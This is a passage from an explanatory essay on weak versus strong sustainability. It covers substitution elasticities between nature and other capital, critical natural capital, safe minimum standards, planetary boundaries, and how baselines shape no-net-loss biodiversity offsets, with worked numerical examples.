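This formula implies a critical level of nature whenever the elasticity σ is below 1. To stay as well off as before, people need more than 0.1^(σ/(1 − σ)) of the original nature, which is 10 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5, 46 per cent at 0.25 and only 0.01 per cent at 0.8. A supporter of the weak rule who accepts an elasticity of 0.5 must therefore also accept a protected minimum. The minimum depends on the goal, and it halves if people would settle for half their present well-being.

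### Replacement in production and in people's lives

A farmer who loses topsoil may still harvest as much wheat by buying fertiliser and machines, which is replacement in production. A family that has to breathe dirty air can receive a higher income, and if that leaves the family as well off as before, the income has replaced clean air in its life. The World Bank uses a separate elasticity for each kind of replacement because one can be high where the other is low. A desalination plant can replace a river for irrigating tomatoes but not for swimming.

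Some losses of nature also damage the capital that is supposed to replace it. The World Bank describes a study by Damania and others that linked deforestation to the health of 700,000 children in 46 countries. Where people had cleared forest upstream, more of the young children downstream had diarrhoea, and more were stunted, which tends to make them less productive as adults. If a country fells its forests to pay for schools, the harm to children's health may therefore offset some of the human capital it gains from the schools.

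### What factories did when energy prices changed

Economists estimate an elasticity in production by looking at how firms respond when prices change. If energy becomes 10 per cent more expensive relative to machines, and factories respond by using 5 per cent more machinery per unit of energy, the elasticity is 0.5. Most of this research began after the 1973 oil crisis, and it covers energy and raw materials because firms keep records of what they pay for them.

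*Is Natural Capital Really Substitutable?* (Cohen, Hepburn and Teytelboym, 2018) reviews these studies. In the 1970s, some economists found that machines replace energy, while others found that firms buy fewer machines when energy prices rise. Much of the disagreement came from a measure that exaggerates small errors when an input is a small share of costs, and energy is under 3 per cent of costs in most industries. With a measure based on the ratio of the two inputs, energy and machines were substitutes in 144 of 148 cases.

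This supports the weak rule less than it seems to, because "substitutes" means only that the elasticity is above zero, and Solow's model requires an elasticity of at least 1. Cohen and colleagues consider Dissou and Ghazal's 2010 study of Canadian industry the most robust they reviewed. Its estimates of the elasticity between machines and energy range from 0.13 to 0.69 in metals and from 0.16 to 0.53 in cement. Beckerman complained in 1995 that Daly and Jacobs confused different meanings of "complement" and "substitute", but the same confusion can also make his own side's case look stronger than it is.

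These low numbers are less alarming for energy than for a stock that only shrinks, because a cement works can run on wind power. Papageorgiou, Saam and Schulte, in the other study that Cohen and colleagues trust, used data from 26 countries and found that clean energy replaces dirty energy fairly well. But *Substitution, natural capital and sustainability* points out that the renewable materials people now use in place of fossil carbon also damage natural capital.

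Cohen and colleagues give nine reasons to distrust most of the other estimates. Many of these estimates use data on whole countries, where it is hard to separate cause from effect because the price of oil and the amount industry buys affect each other. A country may also use less energy because its people have started buying different products, even if each factory works as before. Estimates also depend on scale, since a national grid can replace a coal-fired power station that could hardly replace coal itself. Elasticities change over time too, and some in Dissou and Ghazal's data tripled between the 1960s and the early 2000s.

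The method barely works for the atmosphere, the oceans and most wild species. Firms usually pay nothing to use them, so there are no price changes to study. Supporters of the strong rule worry most about these parts of nature.

Cohen and colleagues therefore turned to engineering studies. Industry has cut the energy it needs per unit of output by about 1 to 1.5 per cent a year, yet its total energy use rose by 79 per cent between 1973 and 2014. Farmers in the United States and western Europe already get yields so close to the maximum that further gains may be expensive. In the 2019 journal version, Cohen and colleagues conclude that substitutability "may be low to moderate". The farming evidence seems stronger, because industry's energy use may have risen only because energy was cheap.

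### What people say they would pay

Economists study replacement in people's lives mostly through surveys that ask how much people would pay for, say, cleaner air or a protected forest. They then compare answers at different incomes. In the constant-elasticity function, if people's other goods grow by 1 per cent and nature stays the same, the amount they would pay for a bit more nature grows by 1/σ per cent. So if people with 10 per cent more income would pay 5 per cent more, σ is 2. If they would pay 20 per cent more, σ is 0.5, which means their extra goods are a poor replacement for nature.

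Drupp, Turk and colleagues (2025), in *Global Evidence on the Income Elasticity of Willingness to Pay*, collected 735 pairs of average income and average willingness to pay from 396 studies in 74 countries. They found that willingness to pay rises by 0.59 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in income. This gives an elasticity of substitution of 1.70, with a 95 per cent range of 1.38 to 2.22.

The World Bank used an earlier version of this research in its 2024 wealth report, with an overall elasticity of 1.3. The table compares the two versions, with 95 per cent ranges in brackets. The figures for single services in the last column are calculated from the income effects that Drupp and colleagues report.

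| What nature provides | World Bank, 2024 | Drupp and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Water regulation | 1.2 (0.9–1.7) | 2.0 (1.3–3.9) |
| Forest services other than timber | 1.2 (0.9–1.8) | 1.5 (1.1–2.6) |
| Spiritual and religious value | 1.2 (0.9–1.7) | 1.1 (0.8–2.0) |
| Biodiversity | 1.3 (1.0–1.8) | 1.3 (1.1–1.7) |
| Climate regulation | 1.4 (0.8–4.0) | 1.3 (1.1–1.7) |
| Beauty | 1.5 (1.1–2.3) | 1.6 (1.3–2.1) |
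| Recreation | 1.7 (1.0–4.8) | 1.4 (1.1–1.8) |
| All services | 1.3 (1.0–1.8) | 1.7 (1.4–2.2) |

All the central estimates are above 1, which favours the weak rule. But the order of the services changed too much between the 2024 table and the figures a year later to be a reliable guide to which ones to protect. The World Bank gave water regulation as an example of something people can't easily replace, but in the newer figures it is the easiest of the seven to replace.

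The estimates behind the overall figure also vary widely. The income effect is 0.28 in Asian studies and 0.82 in European ones, which imply elasticities of about 3.6 and 1.2. Among the quarter of estimates with the highest incomes, the income effect is 1.91, so the elasticity is about 0.5, the value that gave a critical level in the worked example. This last estimate is very uncertain, and Drupp and colleagues found almost no difference when they split the sample in half by income. But if it holds up, nature will become harder to replace as people get richer, and later generations will probably be richer.

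Another weakness of surveys is that people can only put a price on what they know about, and few know how much of their drinking water a particular wetland filters.

### Why small losses reveal so little

The first rows of the table of extra goods show a problem that better surveys can't solve. If people lose 1 per cent of nature, they need 0.11 per cent more goods whether the elasticity is 2 or 0.5. If they lose 10 per cent, they need 1.14 per cent more goods at an elasticity of 2 and 1.25 per cent more at 0.5, and hardly any real data are precise enough to show that difference. But if they lose 90 per cent, a moderate increase in goods can make up for the loss at an elasticity of 2, while no increase is enough at 0.5.

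When a survey offered several levels of change, Drupp and colleagues reasonably used the smallest, because it was nearest to what people had experienced. Most of their evidence compares richer with poorer people, so it isn't about losing nature. The formula assumes that doubling people's goods and halving their nature change scarcity equally.

With an elasticity of 1.7 and the weights used above, people who lost all forests, rivers and clean air would need only 29 per cent more goods to be as well off as before. This is absurd, so the elasticity can't stay at 1.7 as what nature provides falls to zero. Drupp, in *Limits to substitution between ecosystem services and manufactured goods*, therefore used a model in which people need a minimum amount of what nature provides before they will trade any of it. In that model, the average elasticity starts at 2 and falls over time until nature and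 goods become complements, so a measurement taken only at the start would be wrong for later periods.

Ecosystems can also change abruptly. Cohen and colleagues point out that firms that don't know about a tipping point will use up nature as if it were easy to replace. Economists who study those firms will then overestimate how easily other capital can replace nature, because the firms acted without knowing about the tipping point.

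### A dispute that evidence may not settle

Neumayer (2025), in *Resources, the environment, and economic growth*, argues that the choice between weak and strong sustainability depends on "non-falsifiable beliefs" about future substitution and technical progress, so neither position can be proved correct. Suppose a metal runs short and its price triples. An optimist can say that the high price will lead someone to develop a substitute. If that happens, a pessimist can say that the next shortage will be the serious one. Neither prediction has a deadline, so events can't prove either one wrong.

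Neumayer (2000), in *Scarce or abundant?*, accepted that resources might never limit growth, but added that we "cannot know" whether people will overcome every limit. The record so far fits both positions. The shortages that worried Malthus and Jevons didn't come, or haven't come yet. Ecosystems have declined while human well-being has risen, a pattern known as the environmentalist's paradox, which *Beyond the environmentalist's paradox and the debate on weak versus strong sustainability* (2012) traces to the same dispute. Supporters of the weak rule can say that machines and knowledge have made up for the damage, while those who favor the strong rule can say that the damage hasn't reduced well-being yet but will.

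Neumayer seems right that we can't test the general claim that other capital can always replace nature, or the claim that it can't. But governments usually have to decide narrower questions, such as whether fish farms can replace a particular cod fishery within twenty years. A specific prediction with a date can be tested, although if the loss is irreversible, the result may come too late to be useful.

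### Raising nature's price as it becomes scarcer

Supporters of the weak rule have a good reply to all this. A statistician can keep a single total without assuming that nature is easy to replace, as long as she raises its price each year as it becomes scarcer. In the constant-elasticity function,

yearly rise in nature's relative price = (growth of other goods − growth of nature) / σ

Drupp and colleagues used world output per person as their measure of other goods. It grew by 1.82 per cent a year from 1993 to 2016, while they estimated that what nature provides shrank by 1.01 per cent a year. Dividing the 2.83-point gap by an elasticity of substitution of 1.70 gives a rise of about 1.7 per cent a year in the price of what nature provides, relative to other goods. For forests the rise is 1.3 per cent, because forest area is shrinking slowly. When they applied this adjustment to the World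 Bank's 2021 accounts, the value of forest services other than timber rose by 40 per cent, with a range of 20 to 65 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would rise by about 280 per cent.

Discounting nature at a lower rate than other goods has the same effect, since a future benefit then counts for more today. The World Bank tried a rate of 2 per cent for renewable natural capital, with a further adjustment for its slower growth, and kept 4 per cent for everything else. This doubled the share of renewable natural capital in world wealth in 2020, from about 6 to 12 per cent, and reduced estimated growth in wealth per person since 1995 from 21.4 to 17.7 per cent. The correction is significant, but people have still become clearly richer by this measure.

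Whether other capital can replace nature also matters in the economics of climate change. In the 1990s, the economist William Nordhaus found no case for large emission cuts, and many of his critics wanted him to use a lower discount rate. Neumayer (1999) replied in *Global warming* that they had missed the real problem, Nordhaus's assumption that other capital can perfectly replace nature. Drupp and colleagues cite a 2021 study that dropped this assumption and got a social cost of carbon (the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide) 50 per cent higher. Benmir, Mori and colleagues (2025) added natural capital to a similar model and found an increase of only about 12 per cent, but their result is very sensitive to the elasticity.

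That sensitivity is the method's main weakness. Suppose people have lost 80 per cent of nature and have 80 per cent more goods, so the ratio of goods to nature has risen from 1 to 9. If the elasticity is 0.5, nature's relative price should now be 81 times what it was. A statistician who believes the elasticity is 2 will put the price at only 3 times what it was and will conclude that people are better off than before, when they are only just as well off and are close to a loss that nothing can compensate for.

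She could admit that she doesn't know the elasticity. Gollier (2018) works out discount rates for nature when the elasticity changes unpredictably, in *Valuation of natural capital under uncertain substitutability*. But averaging over possible elasticities is hard near a critical level of nature. If elasticities of 2 and 0.5 are equally likely, the average compensation for losing 80 per cent of nature is about 46 per cent more goods. For a loss of 90 per cent there is no finite average, because no amount of goods is enough if the elasticity is 0.5.

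A price that rises along a smooth trend also doesn't help predict a sudden collapse. Drupp and colleagues extend the trends from 1993 to 2016 a hundred years ahead, which is reasonable for a slowly shrinking forest but not for one that may turn into savannah once it becomes dry enough.

The method also assumes that gains in one part of nature can make up for losses in another. The decline of 1.01 per cent a year is a simple average of five indicators: forest area, wildlife populations, extinction risk, air quality and the remaining room for warming. Wildlife populations fell by 2.84 per cent a year and forest area by only 0.11 per cent. If air quality had improved by 5 per cent a year, the average would have shown nature growing slightly while wildlife declined just as fast. Nobody has measured whether cleaner air can make up for the loss of animals. Neumayer (2025), in *Conclusions*, recommends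 a separate measure for each critical form of natural capital, so that an improvement in one can't hide a loss in another.

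## Choosing the parts that may not be traded away: critical natural capital

A separate measure for each critical form of natural capital helps only if someone has decided which forms are critical. Critical natural capital is the part of natural capital whose loss no other capital can compensate for. Leaving something essential off the list of critical forms would deny later generations protection where they need it most, but if the list includes every natural feature, however minor, people can build almost nothing.

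### Five questions about each stock

*A framework for the practical application of the concepts of critical natural capital* (Ekins, Simon and colleagues, 2003) sets out a method for listing the natural capital that may not be traded away. Someone drafting a rule can turn the method into five questions, shown here for a fishery off a coastal village.

1. What does the stock do for people? It may supply resources, absorb waste, support life or add to health and enjoyment in other ways. The fish are food, other species depend on them, and fishing is how the villagers live.
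2. Could anything else do it? Fish farms might supply the food, but they can't take the place of wild fish in the food web.
3. Could people reverse the loss? An overfished stock may recover once fishing stops, but a species that lived only in that bay is gone for good.
4. Where is the threshold below which the stock can't recover, or can't do its work?
5. How large a margin of safety does it need above that threshold?

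Critical natural capital is hard to identify because people notice what nature does for them directly, such as supplying timber, but seldom notice the processes that sustain nature itself until they fail. Ekins and colleagues think all of these processes are probably critical. They accept that an ecosystem may contain species it could do without, but nobody can tell in advance which ones.

The imaginary fish stock from the discussion of Hartwick's rule shows why the margin matters. A stock of N regrows by N × (4 − N) a year, so people can catch 3 a year for ever from a stock of 1 or a stock of 3. Suppose disease cuts the smaller stock to 0.8 and people go on catching 3. The fish regrow by only 2.56, which leaves 0.36 at the end of the year, and people catch the last of them the next year. If disease cuts the larger stock from 3 to 2.8, it regrows by 3.36 and recovers. The threshold for a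 catch of 3 is therefore a stock of 1. People who kept the stock at 2 could lose almost half their fish and still catch 3 a year.

Ekins and colleagues call a function critical if nothing else can replace what it adds to well-being, if its loss would be irreversible, and if that loss would risk "immoderate losses". The last condition helps with a question Beckerman put to Michael Jacobs. Jacobs preferred clean water for the poor to saving a few more species of beetle, and Beckerman asked him for the principle behind that choice. An extinct beetle species is irreplaceable and its loss is irreversible, but that loss is probably not immoderate. This gives Jacobs only part of a principle, however, because "immoderate" is about as vague as Norton's "bearable".

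### Daly's rules

Herman Daly proposed rules that need no list of critical stocks. EnvJustice's *Weak vs. Strong sustainability* gives them as follows:

- Keep the scale of human activity within what natural capital can carry.
- Direct technical progress at using resources more efficiently, not at using more of them.
- Harvest renewable resources no faster than they regrow, and release waste no faster than the environment can absorb it.
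- Use non-renewable resources no faster than people create renewable substitutes.

The harvest rule is the easiest to check, but it doesn't set the size of the stock. In the fish example, people obey it with a stock of 3 or 1, and could obey it with a stock of 0.1 by catching 0.39 a year. The rule therefore needs a minimum stock as well.

The economist Salah El Serafy showed how to finance the rule on non-renewables, by spending part of the revenue and investing the rest. Take the oil field from the wealth accounts, with a rent of $1 billion a year for 25 years and a return of 4 per cent. Its owner can spend $625 million a year and invest $375 million. When the oil runs out, the investments are worth $15.6 billion and yield $625 million a year for ever. (Hartwick's rule requires more saving because it assumes that the rent per barrel rises.)

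EnvJustice remarks that this is closer to weak than to strong sustainability. The two differ in what the owner may buy. Under Daly's rule, the $375 million a year has to go into renewable energy that will completely replace the oil. If $15.6 billion of wind farms can't do that, the owner has broken Daly's rule despite following the financial one.

### A standard that can give way

Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup, an economist at Berkeley, proposed the safe minimum standard in 1952. He observed that many renewable resources have a "critical zone", in which depletion becomes uneconomic, and perhaps impossible, to reverse. The standard requires keeping the resource out of that zone. He thought people should accept a moderate loss, even a likely one, to avoid a much larger but unlikely one.

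One way to apply this is the minimax rule, which is to choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose a wild plant is the only source of resistance to a crop disease that may or may not arrive. Saving its habitat costs 10, and facing the disease without the plant costs 1,000.

| | Loss if the disease comes | Loss if it doesn't | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the plant | 10 | 10 | 10 |
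| Let it die out | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The minimax rule favours saving the plant, and would do so even if the chance of the disease were one in a million and the habitat cost 900, because it ignores probabilities. The economist Richard Bishop therefore wrote in 1978 that people should keep to the standard unless the social cost is unacceptably large.

The minimax rule can also favour extinction, as Richard Ready and Bishop showed in 1991. Suppose the disease is certain to come, and nobody knows whether the plant holds any resistance. If people save the plant and it turns out to be useless, they lose 1,010. If they let it die out, they lose at most 1,000, so minimax favours letting it die out. A safe minimum standard therefore needs a better foundation than minimax. By 1993, in a passage that Ekins and colleagues quote, Bishop was defending policies that add to the natural resources future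 generations inherit, "with an eye towards" what each step costs.

The phrase "unacceptably large" is vague, but the standard still shifts the burden of proof. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, someone who wants to save the plant must show that it is worth more than the project that would destroy it. Under the safe minimum standard, the developer must instead show that saving it would be intolerably expensive. This seems fair when nobody can estimate the plant's value and the loss would be permanent.

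Ekins and colleagues go further in one of their seven principles. They would give up any technology that threatens serious and lasting damage to ecosystems or health, "at whatever level of risk". Taken literally, this would rule out most large dams, since any might burst. Bishop's limit on cost is a better model.

### Measuring the gap

For each critical function, Ekins and colleagues compare the present state with a standard and call the difference the sustainability gap. If a river can absorb 100 tonnes of nitrogen a year and farms release 140, the gap is 40 tonnes. They also work out the cost of closing each gap with current technology and add these costs into one figure for a whole country.

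That figure can fall without any improvement in the environment, for example because water treatment has become cheaper. It also leaves out irreversible losses, because no amount of money will repair them. The cost of saving an endangered species counts towards the total, but drops out when the species dies out. The physical gaps don't have this defect, so a government should publish them as well.

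Usubiaga-Liaño and Ekins (2021) later combined the gaps into an index in *Monitoring the environmental sustainability of countries through the strong environmental sustainability index*, scoring countries on 21 indicators against scientific targets. Because one function of nature can only partly replace another, they averaged the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root.

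The geometric mean is only slightly stricter than an ordinary average. If all 21 indicators count equally and a country scores 100 on twenty of them and 1 on the last, its ordinary average is 95 and its geometric mean is 80, which is still a good mark for a country that has almost lost a critical function. The geometric mean is the Cobb-Douglas formula again, with an elasticity of substitution of 1 between the functions. In an index designed for strong sustainability, one function of nature can thus replace another as easily as machines replace resources in Solow's model.

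The separate scores are more useful than a single score. Suppose a territory does badly at neutralising pollution and well on resources, biodiversity and human health. A single score would make the territory look moderately good at everything, so its government wouldn't know to start with pollution. But even a separate score is only as reliable as its target, and *Toward a reliable assessment of the environmental sustainability of territories* warns that scientists sometimes understand the thresholds poorly.

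### Limits for the whole planet

In 2009 a group of scientists proposed nine planetary boundaries, limits on human pressure meant to keep the Earth livable for people. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research now checks them every year. According to its Planetary Health Check (2026), people have crossed seven of the nine, up from six in 2023.

| Status in September 2026 | Boundaries |
|---|---|
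| Crossed, high risk | Climate change; loss of biosphere integrity; nitrogen and phosphorus flows; synthetic chemicals and other new substances |
| Crossed, increasing risk | Land use; fresh water; ocean acidification |
| Not crossed | Particles in the air; the ozone layer |

Sangomla (2026), in *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*, adds that all seven are getting worse. Particles in the air already exceed safe levels in some regions, such as South Asia, and the recovery of the ozone layer has slowed.

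A boundary differs from a threshold because it includes a margin of safety. Thompson (2026), in *9 'boundaries' keep Earth livable. We've breached 7 of them*, reports that the air held 280 parts per million of carbon dioxide before the industrial revolution and now holds 426. The boundary is 350, which people passed in 1987. Katherine Richardson, who led the 2023 assessment, compared crossing a boundary to having high blood pressure, which makes a heart attack more likely but not certain. Given the margin of safety, it isn't surprising that average incomes have kept rising in the nearly forty years since, and that rise is weak evidence that the limit is too strict.

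The Potsdam researchers call the boundaries "scientifically defined guardrails". Scientists can estimate how the danger grows as carbon dioxide rises, but how much danger to accept is a value judgment, and the margin of safety depends on it.

A country also can't tell whether it is within a global limit until someone has worked out its share, as the German Advisory Council on the Environment did for carbon. If people have already crossed a limit, preventing further decline isn't enough. Holding carbon dioxide at 426 parts per million would satisfy a rule against making things worse, but meeting the boundary would require lowering it to 350.

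### How long should the list be?

*Capital Substitutability and Weak Sustainability Revisited* (Figge 2005) recounts Beckerman's 1994 objection that strong sustainability could forbid all use of non-renewable resources, and Daly's reply that only the "absurdly strong" version does so. Daly's own rule lets a country use up its oil if a renewable resource comes to serve the same purpose.

Daly's reply deals with oil, but it raises a problem for marshes. If a replacement only has to do the same job, it is hard to see why it has to be natural. A treatment plant would be good enough if it cleaned water, stored floodwater and entertained visitors as well as a marsh does. The British philosopher Alan Holland wrote a chapter in 1997 on why "strong sustainability is weak and absurdly strong sustainability is not absurd". DesRoches (2019), in *Some Truths Don't Matter*, cites it as a philosophical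 defence of the version Daly rejected.

Holland seems right that strong sustainability is weak. People who protect a marsh only for its services have no reason to keep it once a machine provides all of those services, so their strong rule becomes a weak one. Anyone who would still keep the marsh must value the marsh itself.

The second half is right if nature's value in itself is one strong reason among several to protect it. Someone can believe that every species deserves to survive and still feed starving people first. The absurdity comes from treating this reason as one that nothing can outweigh, which nobody has to do. Beckerman could then ask how much weight it has, and a planning committee can't work out from a marsh's value in itself when to let a hospital be built there.

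Figge also argued for protecting natural capital, but he accepted that one kind of capital can replace another. He used the theory of investment portfolios to show that replacement can still leave later generations worse off. Suppose a country's harvest has a variance (a measure of how much it fluctuates) of 10 when farmers grow a single crop. If they divide the land equally among n crops whose yields are unrelated, the variance falls to 10/n.

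| Number of crops | Variance of the harvest |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 |

Farmers who go from ten crops to five add 1 to the variance, but going from two to one adds 5. People who dislike risk will want extra capital to make up for the lost variety, and more of it for each further crop lost. Having several crops may therefore be critical even though no single crop is. Someone who checked each crop separately to see whether the others could replace it would miss this.

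Figge's argument can also favour exchange. A country that gets all its energy from oil becomes safer when it adds solar power, so its people might accept somewhat less energy in total. But variety helps only if things don't fail together. Fishing boats and fish fail together, because the boats earn nothing once the fish are gone. A hotter climate can damage all of a country's crops at once, however many it grows, which is a strong reason to put a stable climate near the top of the list.

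### Does it matter whether strong sustainability is true?

DesRoches proposes a very short list of critical natural capital. On his account, something in nature is critical for a person if removing it, with everything else unchanged, would soon end that person's existence. Oxygen qualifies, whatever the person wants. The list depends on the time, the place and the technology available. If chemists invented a "functional water" that did everything in the body that water does, water would no longer be critical. To be a full substitute, functional water would also have to leave people at least as well off.

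Such conditions almost certainly exist, so DesRoches concludes that strong sustainability is probably true, but he thinks this may not matter for policy. Supporters of the weak rule want to sustain production and well-being, and both would end if people ran out of oxygen. They would therefore protect the same things as supporters of the strong rule.

This is convincing for oxygen, because everyone knows that people need it. It is less convincing when nobody is sure what is critical. A supporter of the weak rule watches a total that depends on estimated prices. As the example of elasticities showed, a statistician who overestimates how easily goods replace nature can report that people are better off when they are close to a loss that nothing can compensate for. A supporter of the weak rule who relies on such a report can't see from it that critical capital is being lost, even though she wants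 to protect that capital as much as anyone does.

Ekins and colleagues argue that researchers who begin by keeping the kinds of capital separate may find that some are interchangeable, and can then relax the rule for those. Starting with a single total means assuming from the outset that they are all interchangeable, and the total can't show that this assumption is wrong. Ekins and colleagues overstate this a little, since a long fall in consumption would be evidence against the weak rule, though that evidence might arrive after the fish were gone.

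DesRoches's definition also has trouble with things that are essential together but not individually. Suppose a town has two lakes and could live on either. Removing just one would kill nobody, so by the definition neither lake is critical, and the town may drain one. DesRoches can reply that the critical thing is a minimum quantity of water, whichever lake it comes from. This works, but the town then needs to know that minimum and how much extra to keep for droughts, and it can't learn either from a total of its wealth.

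The larger difficulty is that DesRoches's definition covers so little. Nauruans lost most of their plateau to mining, and they survive on imported food and desalinated water. On his account, the plateau was probably never critical, and Yosemite and the real trees that Barry preferred to plastic ones aren't critical either. DesRoches has shown that weak and strong sustainability agree about survival, but most of the quarrel between them concerns losses like these, which people would survive, and the two rules still give different advice about them. He allows in a note that another definition of critical natural capital might make the strong rule matter for policy, and he mentions that some writers already define it by what people need for their well-being.

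### Floors, with exchange above them

Qasim (2018), in *Some Links between Sustainability and Well-Being*, proposes combining the two rules. Critical natural capital sets limits, and within those limits people may exchange one kind of capital for another as long as the total doesn't fall. In the earlier notation, with Fᵢ as the floor for critical stock i:

P + N + H next year ≥ P + N + H this year

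Nᵢ next year ≥ Fᵢ, for every critical stock i

The country in the earlier example has oil worth 100, forest worth 60, and schools and skills worth 40. Suppose the forest covers 6,000 square kilometres and the floor is 4,000. The country may clear up to 2,000 square kilometres and invest the 20 it is worth in schooling, but it may not clear more, however much it spends on schools.

This is probably the most practical kind of rule. A statistician still has to price the forest, but a wrong price can do only limited damage, because people stop clearing when 4,000 square kilometres remain, whatever the price. The floor has to be set in square kilometres, since a floor set in money would let people clear more forest whenever its price rose.

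But the rule lets the first generation clear all the forest above the floor. Once it has cleared those 2,000 square kilometres, later generations can't clear any, even if they need the land more. The German judges objected to something similar when parliament allowed people in the 2020s to use most of the carbon budget. One remedy is to let each generation clear only a share of the forest that remains above the floor. If the share were a tenth, the first generation could clear 200 square kilometres, the second 180 and the third 162, and the forest would never shrink to its floor.

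Floors can also conflict. Replacing a coal-fired power station with a dam helps to stabilise the climate, but the dam may wipe out a species of river fish. Ekins and colleagues write that people "must" prevent the destabilisation of the climate and must "absolutely" protect critical ecosystems, but they don't say which duty comes first. Anyone who writes a rule with several floors has to rank them or name someone to rank them.

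It is also unclear who should decide what counts as critical. Ekins and colleagues think that natural scientists can largely set the standards for pollution, harvests and life support. For landscapes, they cite criteria such as rarity, historical continuity, accessibility and popularity. But popularity today is a poor guide to what later generations will value, since a valley that nobody visits now would score badly even if people born later would have loved it.

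Ekins and colleagues want whoever makes these judgements to say which parts rest on science, which on ethics and which on an attitude to risk, and to identify who causes the damage and who bears it. They treat how fast a country should close its gaps as a political decision. This division is reasonable, but a government that can set a floor can usually lower it when it becomes expensive. Germany made lowering its floor harder by putting its duty to future generations in the constitution, which parliament can change only with a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Ecuador's voters set a floor for Yasuní in a 2023 referendum, but most of the oil field was still operating three years later.

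## Setting the reference level: past state, projected trend or target

About three quarters of the Aral Sea has turned from salt lake into dry scrubland in recent decades. A government that promised to keep the sea as it was in 1960 would have to bring most of the water back, while one that chose 2000 could leave much of the old seabed dry. Both could say they were keeping the sea intact. *Importance of Baseline Specification in Evaluating Conservation Interventions* (Bull, Gordon and colleagues, 2014) uses this case to show how much the choice of baseline matters.

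Environmental policies usually promise "no net loss", a phrase George H. W. Bush made popular in his 1988 presidential campaign. Under these policies, people may destroy some nature if they make up for it elsewhere with a biodiversity offset, such as a restored meadow. By 2018, more than 80 countries required or allowed such offsets. In *The many meanings of no net loss in environmental policy*, Maron, Brownlie and colleagues (2018) call the phrase "meaningless in isolation", because a loss is always relative to a reference level and most of the policies they reviewed don't clearly state one.

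### Five baselines in use

| Baseline | A policy that uses it | What people compare the result with |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Kyoto Protocol | A country's greenhouse gas emissions in 1990 |
| The state people inherit | Biodiversity net gain in England | A site's value just before building starts |
| A projected trend | Australia's national offsets policy | What would have happened with neither the development nor the offset |
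| An ecological threshold | The European Union's nature directives | A species or habitat in good enough condition to last |
| An agreed target | South Africa's draft offsets policy | A set area of each type of vegetation |

A fixed date is the easiest reference level to check if someone took measurements at the time, but it works badly if the date is still in the future. Campaigners and governments called for zero net deforestation by 2020 without specifying a number of hectares, so nobody knew how much forest the pledge would protect, and landowners had a reason to clear their forest before then.

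The European directives aim for "favourable conservation status", which is close to a threshold. In practice, according to Maron and colleagues, governments mostly try to keep species and habitats in their current state, whether or not that state is favourable. A threshold is of little use if officials use the current state in its place.

South Africa is unusually open about how much nature it expects to lose. If 1,000 hectares of a type of vegetation remain and the target is 800, developers must protect four hectares for each one they clear. Once all the land has been cleared or protected, 800 hectares are left. But agreeing on a target doesn't ensure that anyone meets it. Governments adopted the Kunming-Montreal framework, a set of global targets for nature, in 2022, and Eco-Business' *Rebalancing nature's books* describes the marks in the framework's first report card, issued in 2026,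 as "dismal".

A projected trend can include or exclude new development. AI researchers have also tried projected trends as baselines for their agents. Maron and colleagues point out that including new development makes no sense for a no-net-loss policy. If people would have cleared 100 hectares of forest without the policy and clear 99 with it, they can report a net gain. Excluding new development is more reasonable, but it can still hide a large loss.

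### How a fifth of a habitat can disappear without a net loss

Suppose a region has 1,000 hectares of habitat, and officials assume it will lose 20 per cent over eleven years, or about 2 per cent a year. A developer clears 100 hectares and permanently protects another 400.

1. Without the project, 800 hectares would be left after eleven years.
2. The 100 cleared hectares would have shrunk to 80 anyway, so the developer owes 80.
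3. The 400 protected hectares would have shrunk to 320, so protecting them saves 80.
4. The other 500 hectares shrink to 400. With the 400 protected ones, 800 are left.

The outcome matches the projected trend, so the developer can report no net loss even though a fifth of the habitat is gone. The developer has protected four hectares for each one cleared, the same ratio as in the South African example and one that Queensland has also used. South Africans would call the result a planned loss of 200 hectares.

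If the habitat would have stayed the same without the project, instead of declining as assumed, the project has caused a loss of 100 hectares. Protecting the 400 hectares would then have prevented no loss, because nothing was threatening them.

A gloomier forecast also makes the developer's task easier:

| Assumed loss over eleven years | Hectares the developer must protect | Hectares left if the forecast is right | Hectares left if there was no decline |
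|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 20% | 400 | 800 | 900 |
| 50% | 100 | 500 | 900 |

Australian governments have made such forecasts. Maron, Bull and colleagues (2015), in *Locking in loss*, compared the declines implied by offset policies across Australia with recent losses of woody vegetation. Every jurisdiction gave credit for protecting existing habitat, but few stated how fast they assumed it was declining. The implied rates reached 4.2 per cent a year and were on average more than five times as steep as recent losses. At 4.2 per cent a year, the developer in the example would have to protect only about 166 hectares.

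If the true decline in the example was a fifth of the assumed 2 per cent a year, about 957 hectares would have survived without the project and about 878 with it, so the project left the region with nearly 80 fewer hectares. The Australian assumptions could still be right if the vegetation's condition was getting worse much faster than its area was shrinking. But where Maron and colleagues could separate condition from area, they found no such assumption in the policies.

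Restoring habitat instead of protecting it doesn't solve the problem. Under the same forecast, the developer would have to restore only 80 hectares to replace the 100 cleared. If the forecast was false, the developer has caused a net loss of 20 hectares. Pannell Discussions (2025), an Australian economist's blog, warns that "whatever is assumed will become the reality".

The blog also describes a South Australian rule, meant to prevent long-term decline, that offsets must deliver benefits 10 per cent greater than the damage. This makes little difference in the example. The developer would owe 88 hectares instead of 80 and would have to protect 440, which leaves 808 hectares instead of 800.

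### Saving something from a threat that the rule already covers

Even when a forecast is accurate, using it as the reference level can mean crediting someone who has achieved nothing. Maron and colleagues imagine a mining company whose new mine will destroy 500 plants of a threatened species. The company offers to protect another part of its land, where 700 of the plants grow and later mining is 80 per cent likely. It claims to save 560 plants (80 per cent of 700), more than it destroys.

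The real benefit is zero. Whoever mined that land later would have had to offset the 700 plants too, so there was no net loss to prevent. The company would do better to buy a neighbouring farm where 600 of the plants grow and cattle are expected to destroy 200 of them. The offset rule doesn't cover grazing, so removing the cattle would save those 200 plants, and another 50 may grow. Even then, the benefit would be only 250 plants, half of what the company owes.

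A forecast used as a baseline must therefore leave out every loss that someone would have to repair under the rule. These losses are easy to include by mistake, because mining is the biggest threat to the 700 plants.

### One result, three verdicts

Bull and colleagues modelled a hundred years of development with offsets, with nature declining, stable or recovering, and judged the results against different baselines. The table applies their approach to the 1,000 hectares. The developer clears 100 hectares and immediately creates 100 new ones, which stay in good condition. The last three columns show the gain or loss in hectares.

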